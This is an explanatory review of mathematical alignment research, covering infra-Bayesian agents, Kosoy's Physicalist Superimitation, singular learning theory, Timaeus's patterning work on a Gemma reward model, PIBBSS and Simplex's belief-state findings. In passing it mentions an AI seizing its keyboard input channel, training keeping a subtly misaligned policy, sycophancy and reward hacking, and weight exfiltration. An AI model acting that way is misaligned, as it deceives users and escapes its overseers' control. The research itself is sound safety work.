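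In their main experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts safe and risky worlds in the same credal set and guards against the worse of them. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, it suffered a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs, compared with 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the credal set's benefit was protection against a badly wrong prior.

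This protection led to much higher regret when there was little danger. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so the infra-Bayesian agent lost as much as if it had chosen the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

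The result makes more precise the common complaint that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic. Kosoy answers that complaint with a definition of regret that requires a learner to exploit any true hypothesis that guarantees a higher reward. But a learner has to test the better hypothesis to benefit from it. Kosoy's bandit algorithm would treat "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses and begin with the optimistic one, so it would pull the arm that might lose 1,000. An occasional loss is acceptable in a bandit because the agent always gets another round. If the loss were permanent, neither worst-case reasoning nor starting with the optimistic hypothesis would be satisfactory, and the agent would need advice or another source of knowledge about the danger.

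Aryal and colleagues also tried their agent on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. In their version, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box and is otherwise empty. The agent may take the opaque box or both. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$, so taking only the opaque box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent took only the opaque box when $\alpha$ was above this threshold and both boxes when it was below.

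Kosoy regards the puzzle as a case of non-realizability. The predictor simulates the agent, so the agent cannot also simulate the predictor. The experiment does not test this, because the programmers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn.

### From theorems to an aligned system

Kosoy described to Petillo three ways the theory could eventually matter. If somebody works out why deep learning succeeds, researchers could combine that explanation with the theory of agents to prove things about real networks. Singular learning theory, which uses learning theory for a different purpose, may contribute to such an explanation. Researchers might also design a new kind of AI that does not use deep learning and whose behaviour they understand from the start. If neither works, they could prove that a simple algorithm is aligned and build a practical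 system by analogy with it. Researchers developed deep Q-learning, a method for training networks to act, in a similar way from a simpler algorithm that mathematicians understood.

Her most concrete proposal for alignment is Physicalist Superimitation. It builds on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a version of the theory in which an agent has beliefs about which computations the universe is running. Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, discusses this version as an approach to "naturalized induction", the problem of how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

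An AI of this kind would first work out which computations the universe is running and which of them are agents. It would then use causal relationships to identify one of them as its user, and infer what the user wants from both their reasoning and their behaviour. It would model the user as still learning and sometimes making mistakes. Many simpler methods of learning values treat whatever arrives through one channel, such as a keyboard, as the person's wishes, which gives the AI a reason to take control of the keyboard. Kosoy's proposal is meant to avoid this by identifying the person with a computation.

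This is the closest the agenda comes to defining an aligned agent, and Kosoy herself calls it "semi-formal". The regret bounds for bandits and episodes cover none of its steps. Even a perfect version would leave hard questions about people open, such as whether a person's reasoning contains a single consistent set of goals for the AI to find.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also has its own monotonicity problem. In Kosoy's original version, an agent can prefer that a computation runs or be indifferent to whether it does, but it can never prefer that it doesn't run. If a mind is a computation, such an agent cannot want to prevent a mind from existing, however much that mind would suffer. Many people do have such preferences, so an AI that could represent only monotone goals would misunderstand them. To succeed, Physicalist Superimitation would have to remove this restriction or show that human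 values can be expressed within it.

The most common objection is that this work is too far from the systems that companies are building. One critic doubted that explicit probabilistic methods would soon compete with huge neural networks at tasks such as predicting text, or that anyone could complete a theory of agents. Kosoy replied that researchers need the theory before they can judge which approach is promising. She declined to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information might be dangerous. Her caution is understandable, but it means outsiders can't assess this part of the agenda.

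In the interview with Petillo, she argues more broadly that experiments alone cannot show how a much more powerful system will behave. A trend may hold for years and then break, and without a theory nobody can predict where. She compares AI with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that explanation, people would have only a correlation to argue about. She also argues that developers cannot rely on trial and error when a single error could kill everyone.

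These are good reasons to want a theory, but they do not show that this one will be ready in time. When Kosoy gave the interview, before her thesis appeared in May 2024, she thought dangerous AI was probably still several decades away. She said she expected more time than other people at MIRI did, and that theory would still be the most important work if governments managed to delay AI.

### People and money

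Kosoy leads the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Appel also works. Her profile lists her as director of AI research at ALTER and as a doctoral student at the Technion in Haifa, where her thesis research is the same as her work for CORAL. Her doctoral work connects the agenda to academic learning theory, a connection most of the former MIRI theorists lack. Kosoy has also taught the agenda to newcomers through MATS, and Shallow Review lists six papers on it for 2025.

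Both of CORAL's 2025 papers list the same four funders: MIRI, the charity Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Kosoy also sought money to hire a third researcher through a funding request titled *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, but its page shows that it raised nothing.

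## What can singular learning theory reveal about a trained network?

Singular learning theory (SLT) can reveal how tightly the training data constrain a network's weights, when that constraint changes during training, and which training examples affect it. It has not yet revealed a network's goals. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded SLT, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. SLT is one attempt to provide the explanation of deep learning that Kosoy's agenda still lacks, and it applies to the kind of network that companies train.

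### Why neural networks need a different theory

Classical large-sample theory assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameter settings give different predictions and a small change in any parameter has a measurable effect. As data accumulate, such a model's posterior (the probability a Bayesian gives each parameter setting after seeing the data) approaches a bell curve around the single best setting.

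Neural networks break these assumptions. A tiny network that multiplies its input $x$ by two weights in turn computes $abx$. The settings $a=2, b=3$ and $a=1, b=6$ give the same function, and so does every other point on the curve $ab=6$. If the best function is zero, the best settings form the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin, a shape no bell curve has. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how complex such a model is, because some of them may have no effect.

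Watanabe replaced the parameter count with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. It describes how fast the set of good settings shrinks as the standard for "good" rises. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best. For small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant, apart from a logarithmic factor that matters less. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to show that a number $\lambda$ with this property exists even when the best settings form a complicated shape.

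Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is below 0.0001 when $w$ is between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and has width 0.2. For a permitted loss of $\epsilon$, the two widths are $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is the exponent, so it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Each time the permitted loss halves, it takes $\lambda$ more bits to specify a good enough setting.

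A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. In a regular model with $d$ parameters, the loss grows quadratically in every direction around its minimum, so $\lambda = d/2$. In a neural network, $\lambda$ can be much smaller, and a lower value means a simpler solution.

### How accuracy competes with simplicity

Watanabe's free energy formula gives the share of the posterior that lies in a region around a particular solution. The share is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where the free energy $F$ is approximately

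$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss per example at the best setting in the region, $\lambda$ is the region's learning coefficient, and the logarithm is natural. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity.

The second term comes from the volume law. With $n$ examples, a learner can't reliably tell apart settings whose average losses differ by much less than $1/n$. The settings it can't distinguish from the best one fill a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$, and the negative logarithm of that volume is about $\lambda \log n$.

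Now compare a simple solution, with an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda = 5$, with an accurate one that has no excess loss and $\lambda = 20$. After 1,000 examples the simple solution has a free energy of about 45 and the accurate one has 138, so nearly all the posterior is around the simple solution. After 20,000 examples the figures are about 250 and 198, and the accurate solution wins. They are equal when

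$$0.01\,n = 15 \log n,$$

which happens near $n = 14{,}360$. The change is abrupt. A thousand examples before that point, the formula favours the simple solution by more than 7,000 to 1, and a thousand examples after it favours the accurate one by about 8,000 to 1.

SLT researchers call such a switch a Bayesian phase transition. It leads to their main prediction about training, that a network should stay with a simple, inaccurate solution for a while and then move fairly quickly to a more complex and accurate one. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the posterior favours the one with the lower $\lambda$ however much data there is.

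### Measuring complexity near the trained weights

Training leaves a network at one setting of its parameters, so researchers want to know $\lambda$ near that setting. This is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that smoothly relabelling the parameters leaves the LLC unchanged, so it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

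Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly. Lau's method instead explores the neighbourhood by sampling. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, a program repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss and adds random noise, while a pull like that of a spring keeps the weights from wandering too far. This procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The estimate is

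$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

where the expectation is the average loss over the sampled weights and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. If most directions around $w^*$ are steep, the noise keeps pushing the loss up and the estimate is high.

The two one-weight examples show why this works. Without the spring, the sampler visits $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L(w)}$. The average loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 and 1/4, the correct coefficients. In a real network, the spring, the step size and the finite number of samples also affect the estimate.

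### Timaeus and the stages of training

The research organisation Timaeus started in October 2023 to apply singular learning theory to alignment, in collaboration with the mathematician Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. It began with four people and $145,000. Its first programme was developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by following how it forms during training.

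In its first progress report, about four months later, Timaeus said it had initially been unsure whether anyone could estimate SLT's quantities for networks of a useful size, or whether the theory's predictions would hold for realistic models. It had also not known how often structure forms in phase transitions, or whether researchers could detect those transitions.

On the first question, the estimator had given accurate answers for networks of up to 100 million parameters. These were deep linear networks, a simple kind for which mathematicians can calculate the true value. On the second, the group had found transitions in a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned linear regression and in a 3-million-parameter language model. The language model had two layers with eight attention heads each. (An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in the text.)

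The language model went through five stages. It learned which words tend to follow each other before it learned to continue repeated phrases. For example, once "the cat" had appeared, it expected "cat" after a later "the". The LLC marked the boundaries between stages even where the loss curve looked smooth. But some transitions were slow when measured in training steps, so Timaeus replaced the term "phase transitions" with "developmental stages". This was a retreat from the original idea, but slow transitions are still useful to an organisation that wants to know when a network acquires an ability.

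Later work on the regression transformers gave a clearer test of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity in Watanabe's formula. The networks memorised their training tasks when there were few of them and learned a general method when there were many. At intermediate numbers of tasks, they first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorisation. The LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, which fits the explanation that the complexity of memorisation came to outweigh its extra accuracy.

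By early 2025 Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year. It wrote that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability", and that a few hundred samples were often enough even for large models. It was more careful about whether the methods would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters and whether understanding training this way would make AI safer, neither of which its results established.

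Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the LLC on the Pythia family of language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nobody knows the true LLC of such a model, so they looked for an independent check. If a solution is simple, it should survive when someone stores its weights less precisely. Their theory predicts that the number of bits needed for each weight is about

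$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

for a model with $d$ parameters and a tolerated loss increase of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1/1024$, a model in which the data fix every weight would need five bits per weight, and one with $\lambda/d = 0.1$ would need one bit.

Over a large range of training checkpoints, models with higher LLC estimates had to be stored at proportionally finer precision, with a linear fit of $R^2 = 0.98$. This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about complexity, but weaker evidence that they equal the true LLC. The fits left out some checkpoints, and the main test allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, whereas the theory concerns increases close to zero. Urdshals and colleagues say the estimates probably differ from the true values.

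### From reading a network to choosing its data

Timaeus's case for using SLT in alignment starts from the fact that developers shape AI systems mostly through training data. The data determine the loss for every setting of the weights, and this loss landscape guides training. Training selects the algorithms inside the network, and these determine how it behaves in new situations. If researchers understood each link, they could infer a network's structure from the landscape around its weights, and eventually choose data that produce the structure they want.

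The main tool for both purposes is the susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced for language models. It measures how some property of the network would respond if one training example counted for slightly more. Let $\phi$ be the property, for example how much the loss rises when only one attention head's weights vary. Let $\ell_z$ be the loss on example $z$ and $L$ the average loss. The susceptibility is

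$$\chi_z = -\mathrm{Cov}\,[\,\phi,\ \ell_z - L\,],$$

where the covariance runs over sampled weights near the trained ones. If the sampled settings with an unusually low loss on $z$ also tend to have a high $\phi$, giving $z$ more weight should raise $\phi$. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without retraining the network.

In 2025, Kreer and colleagues proposed Bayesian influence functions, which use almost the same covariance to estimate how a training example affects the model's behaviour. Older influence functions rely on the curvature of the loss at a single parameter setting, which causes problems when the loss is flat in many directions, so the Bayesian version averages over nearby settings.

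*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped pieces of text by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 clusters that people could interpret. About half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found, which suggests that both methods detect some of the same structure. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) used susceptibilities to choose more informative training examples for a transformer that models percolation, the random formation of connected paths on a grid.

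Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran the calculation in reverse. If a change $dh$ in the data produces a change $d\mu = \chi\,dh$ in the network's properties, then the smallest change in the data that produces a desired $d\mu$ is

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities.

They first tried this on the 3-million-parameter language model, whose induction heads continue repeated phrases. When they removed the loss on the text that most strongly engaged these heads, the heads hardly formed. Quadrupling that loss made the heads form sooner, and the model often had three of them instead of the one typical of an ordinary model.

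A second experiment tested whether it is possible to control which rule a network learns when the training data fit more than one. Small transformers had to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. A model could check the nesting itself, or it could use a cruder rule and check only that there were as many opening as closing parentheses. Wang and Murfet trained the models on data where the two rules always agree, so either would give perfect accuracy. They then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which the cruder rule wrongly accepts.

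With the original data, average accuracy on these strings was 31 per cent. Susceptibilities suggested that adding otherwise valid strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end would raise the LLC of the nesting solution. After Wang and Murfet added such strings, all 100 retrained models learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4 per cent. A different addition, which should have made counting more complex, raised accuracy to about 50 per cent. These effects are striking because neither addition included a string on which the rules disagree.

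The second addition worked, but the theory's explanation of why was partly wrong. The addition lowered the measured LLC of both solutions, with a larger drop for the nesting solution. Susceptibilities predict the response to tiny changes in the data, and this change was larger.

### The largest test so far

In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a problem that AI developers face. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and many give higher scores to answers that are longer or more elaborately formatted. The paper used susceptibilities to correct this bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2. By then Wang and Murfet had moved from Timaeus to Resolution.

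They calculated a new weight for each of 74,508 training pairs, each consisting of a preferred and a rejected answer, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on comparisons where the worse answer has the more impressive style, but fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent where the better answer does. The model became less biased towards style, as intended, but its overall accuracy on the benchmark barely changed.

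Readable weights can help researchers trace and reduce side effects. One side effect was that accuracy fell by 44 points on the easy version of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A good reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal on these questions. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was much longer. When they restored the original weight of these pairs, the drop shrank to 13 points and the correction for style remained.

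The same weights worked almost as well for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, raising its accuracy on the difficult comparisons by 13.6 points. They raised accuracy by only 2.8 points for a Llama model, which belongs to a different family. The researchers calculated susceptibilities only for models of up to 9 billion parameters, although in early 2025 Timaeus had planned to reach tens of billions, and possibly hundreds of billions.

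The calculation took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors. A competing method, which suppresses formatting features while the model runs and needs no retraining, has produced a gain of 13.2 points on another model. Other developers, using a model of about the same size, have reached 93.5 per cent on the difficult comparisons by collecting tens of millions of new preference pairs. Patterning uses far less new data, but its accuracy alone is not yet a reason to choose it. Wang and colleagues also used the same benchmark to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted their main independent benchmark when choosing settings.

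### Agents that learn in stages

Reward models only score answers, but many alignment researchers worry about systems that act. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends Watanabe's formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is central to Kosoy's agenda. The proof requires, roughly, that no agent can earn more reward in a lucky run than the best policy earns on average. This holds, for example, when actions have fully predictable effects and the network can represent an optimal policy.

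One study tested the theory on a simulated mouse in a grid of 121 squares. In some training episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and take the cheese if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for these phases were 28, 126 and 329. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. Within the last phase the LLC gradually fell again although the behaviour hardly changed, which suggests that the network was developing a simpler way to do the same thing.

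If training had stopped in the second phase, the designer would have had a mouse that wanted the corner when the goal was the cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that this could happen with more serious goals. Kosoy's kind of guarantee applies to an agent that comes close enough to optimal behaviour. By the free energy formula, a learner can prefer a misaligned policy with extra regret $\delta G$ to an aligned one whose learning coefficient is higher by $\delta\lambda$, as long as

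$$\delta\lambda > \frac{n}{\log n}\,\delta G.$$

The difference between the second and third phases was about 203. If that were the true $\delta\lambda$, a Bayesian learner with a million episodes would keep the worse policy whenever the gap in regret was below about 0.003. A policy that misbehaves only in rare situations could easily have a gap that small. This is a precise reason to distrust good average performance, but it relies on the learner behaving like a Bayesian.

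### Does the theory describe real training?

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent rather than by sampling from a posterior. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point and may never reach a solution that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between the two a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship an open problem. They defend the theory on the grounds that many of its predictions about ordinary training come true. The experiments with parentheses are the best evidence for this, because changes in the data had large effects in the predicted direction. The rise in the LLC as the loss falls is weaker evidence, since other theories could also predict that networks become more complex as they learn.

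Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on inputs they have not seen. SLT does show that a Bayesian learner's expected excess error on new examples is about $\lambda/n$, so a simpler solution, with a lower $\lambda$, should predict better. But this result applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, and it takes $\lambda$ as given. It does not explain why functions that are useful in the real world should have a low $\lambda$ in a neural network, and a badly designed architecture could make useless functions simple.

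Timaeus mentioned Skalse's criticism in its first report and planned a research programme to study which solutions networks tend to learn. Which solution a network learns matters for alignment even if its predictions are good. In the parentheses experiment, both rules fit the training data perfectly, and the free energy formula does not indicate which one a person wanted.

The estimates are also open to doubt, partly because they depend on settings such as the strength of the spring and the size of the noise. Timaeus reported that borrowing techniques from modern training algorithms had made the results less sensitive to these settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between their samples and the intended posterior is still "not under good theoretical control".

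The most detailed outside test came in November 2026 from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets. They identified 26 components responsible for this behavior by removing or altering components and observing how the predictions changed. They then compared this circuit with the geometry around the weights at 154 points in training.

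With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling close to the trained network. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left almost no information from the data. Ji and colleagues therefore used only samples that preserved the predictions. In that region, the ordinary curvature of the loss accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the correction for fourth-power effects was typically 0.03 per cent of it. The distinction between $w^2$ and $w^4$, which is central to the theory's appeal, had almost no practical effect there.

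This raises the question of what earlier estimates were measuring, though it doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorems, which describe the limit of ever smaller losses. The wider-ranging sampler may still pick up something useful, since its estimates followed how the model learned to track the most recent unmatched bracket, and none of the strictly local measures did.

The estimates only partly matched the circuit. At the end of training, ranking the model's 144 components by LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the damage from removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. The number of constrained directions also hardly tracked the growing influence of the circuit's own components, because that influence grew along directions the data already constrained.

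*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises a different problem. Susceptibilities come from samples around one trained network, so they don't show whether the response would be the same if training continued several times from that point. Wang and Murfet partly addressed this by repeating the retraining experiments with different random starting points, but only for a few chosen interventions, not for susceptibilities in general.

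### Has it made any AI system safer?

In early 2025 Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. In two projects with the UK AI Security Institute, it was studying whether SLT could distinguish a model that understands a test from one that has memorised the answers, and how far a thief could compress a model's weights to smuggle them out. The compression work became the Pythia paper, which links the LLC to compressibility but does not establish how small a stolen model could be.

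The corrected reward model is the closest thing to a demonstrated alignment gain. Wang and colleagues treat stylistic bias as a test case, arguing that developers who cannot control it have little reason to expect control over more consequential behaviour. But a benchmark can vary an answer's style without changing its substance, and nobody has an equally clean test for most of the behaviour that alignment researchers fear. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) are harder to separate from real quality. They propose to target the behaviour of the language model that the reward model trains next.

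## What have interdisciplinary fellowships and conferences produced?

The clearest product of the interdisciplinary programmes is the work of Simplex, a research organisation whose theory predicted an intricate pattern inside small neural networks and, by 2026, inside ordinary language models. The fellowships have also introduced dozens of academics to AI safety, but most of the evidence about what this achieved comes from their organisers.

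The main fellowship is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which Nora Ammann and a colleague, TJ, founded in 2021. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence. It recruits people from sciences that have long studied intelligent behaviour in brains, ant colonies, markets and legal systems, and has them work on AI safety problems. These systems serve as proxies for superintelligent AI, which nobody can study yet. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research lead, argued in a discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS* that today's AI systems are also only proxies for the ones people worry about, though arguably better proxies than biological and social systems.

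Singular learning theory reached the field in a similar way. PIBBSS credits one of its board members, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, with recruiting Daniel Murfet.

### The fellowship and its alumni

PIBBSS looks for people who already know another subject well, unlike AFFINE, which trains new theorists. Its fellows usually have a doctorate or are close to one. Each joins a reading group on AI risk and, afterwards or at the same time, spends three months on a project, normally with an alignment researcher as mentor.

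The 2022 cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology and two from economics. The 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and the 2024 cohort had 12. In its funding appeal, PIBBSS put the cost of an extra fellow at about $30,000. Principles of Intelligence's *Connecting scientists* puts the current size of the summer programme at about 20 fellows. The organisation has also added a winter fellowship in Cape Town, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027.

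PIBBSS's organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research. They were less happy that fellows had written up so little of it by the end of the summer. Fellows also found it hard to connect ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to the training of real AI systems, partly because they did not know enough machine learning.

In their *Retrospective* on 2023, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić reported better research and more experienced fellows. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024 reports that six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks).

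These evaluations show that mentors found the fellows useful, but they are much weaker evidence that the programme changed fellows' careers. The organisers assessed their own programme, only some mentors answered the surveys, and there was no comparison with similar academics who did not take part. Former fellows have gone to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard, but this list does not show what proportion of fellows stayed in the field or would have entered it anyway.

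Some individual results are easier to judge. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, used his fellowship to work out how strict liability and punitive damages could make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Magdalena Wache worked on factored space models, the theory of causation that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2024. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, derived further terms of Watanabe's free energy formula. All three applied methods from their training to a specific problem, although Weil's concerned governance rather than how to align AI.

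### Where Simplex came from

In January 2024 PIBBSS began supporting a few established researchers for longer periods, as "affiliates". One was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who had worked at Stanford. He founded Simplex with the physicist Paul Riechers. Their first paper on transformers, which Teixeira co-authored, lists Shai under both Simplex and PIBBSS.

So PIBBSS did help Simplex, but it deserves only part of the credit. Gietelink Oldenziel had helped bring Riechers into the field, and the theory the two men used was much older than either organisation. Ammann considers Simplex a great example of what PIBBSS can do for an early research idea, but notes that this idea was already relatively mature when PIBBSS took it on.

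### Predicting a process with hidden states

Filan (2024), in *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, introduces computational mechanics as a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes. The theory describes what an observer who sees only the output of a process with hidden states must remember in order to predict that output as well as possible.

Suppose a machine cycles through three states, A, B and C, in that order. It prints 0 in state A, 1 in state B, and 0 or 1 at random in state C. An observer who knows this but starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of one third. If the machine then prints 1, it was either in B, which always prints 1, or in C, which does so half the time. It has since moved to the next state, so it is now twice as likely to be in C as in A.

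In general, let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities the observer gives to the states, which Simplex calls the belief state. Let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entries give the chance that the machine, starting in one state, prints $x$ and moves to another. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

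A belief state contains more than a forecast of the next symbol, because two belief states can give the same forecast for that symbol but different forecasts for the one after it. If the first two symbols are 01, the machine must be in C. If they are 10, it is equally likely to be in A or B. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three-quarters chance of being 1 in the second.

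A point in a triangle can represent three probabilities that add up to one, with each corner standing for certainty. Each new symbol moves the point. For some processes, repeated updates produce a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The theory predicts the exact pattern for each process, so researchers can look for it inside a network trained on that process's output.

### The pattern inside a small transformer

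In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on strings with a three-letter alphabet, generated by a process called Mess3. The network saw only the letters. Its residual stream, the internal state at each position, was a list of 64 numbers. The researchers calculated the ideal observer's belief after every possible input and used linear regression to look for those beliefs in the 64 numbers.

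They found the predicted fractal on a flat plane within the network's activity. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02 in a triangle with sides of about 1.4. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the fractal was not just a product of the regression.

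Mess3 cannot show whether a network represents more than its forecast of the next symbol, because in that process the forecast determines the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which generates two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give identical forecasts for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) but only weakly followed distances between forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

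This is impressive for a theory that wasn't designed for transformers. But the processes had at most five hidden states, and the experiment showed that beliefs were present but not that the network used them. The linear form is also not inevitable, since someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without it.

### From toy networks to language models

Beliefs are updated sequentially, one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues worked out the pattern that forms when an attention layer can only add up separate contributions from earlier positions. This pattern is a different fractal, which the network's later components turn into the full one. Simplex reports that the intermediate pattern appeared in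 real networks roughly as predicted, with some deviations it has not yet explained.

The number of hidden states was a bigger obstacle. If the world has $N$ independent parts with three states each, a single belief covering every combination of states needs $3^N - 1$ dimensions. Eight parts would need 6,560, more than the 4,096 in the residual stream of Qwen3.5-9B, a current open model. Keeping a separate belief about each part needs only $2N$ dimensions, or 16 for eight parts.

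In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a network uses. They combined five processes into a single stream of tokens with no visible parts. A belief about all combinations of the processes' states would vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process would vary in 10. During training, the network's activity shrank to about 10 dimensions, and a network wide enough for all 242 behaved similarly. When the processes were not independent, networks still began by representing them separately, which made predictions somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only later.

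This makes it more plausible that large models contain small, separate structures that people could find. It also suggests that a model could go wrong by treating connected things as unrelated. But in these experiments each part's belief matched its next forecast exactly, so the results do not show whether the networks kept anything more than that forecast.

The largest test came in September 2026, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing open language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes. Most of the processes were new, so the models had almost certainly never seen them. Without further training, the models had to work out the process from the prompt and keep track of its hidden state.

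Linear regression recovered the correct beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of process, the models' activity contained information about beliefs that the next-letter forecast could not explain. But part of the high score comes from the method, because sequences with little or no long-range structure also scored surprisingly high in most families. The difference between their scores and those of the real sequences is better evidence, and it was generally larger for the processes where the theory predicted it would be.

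Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions with another one, and the model's prediction moved towards what the new belief implied. A random belief did not have this effect. This goes beyond the 2024 result because it suggests that models use the representation. But every belief includes a forecast of the next letter, and changing that forecast alone might explain the effect. It is still unresolved whether models use the rest of the belief for later predictions.

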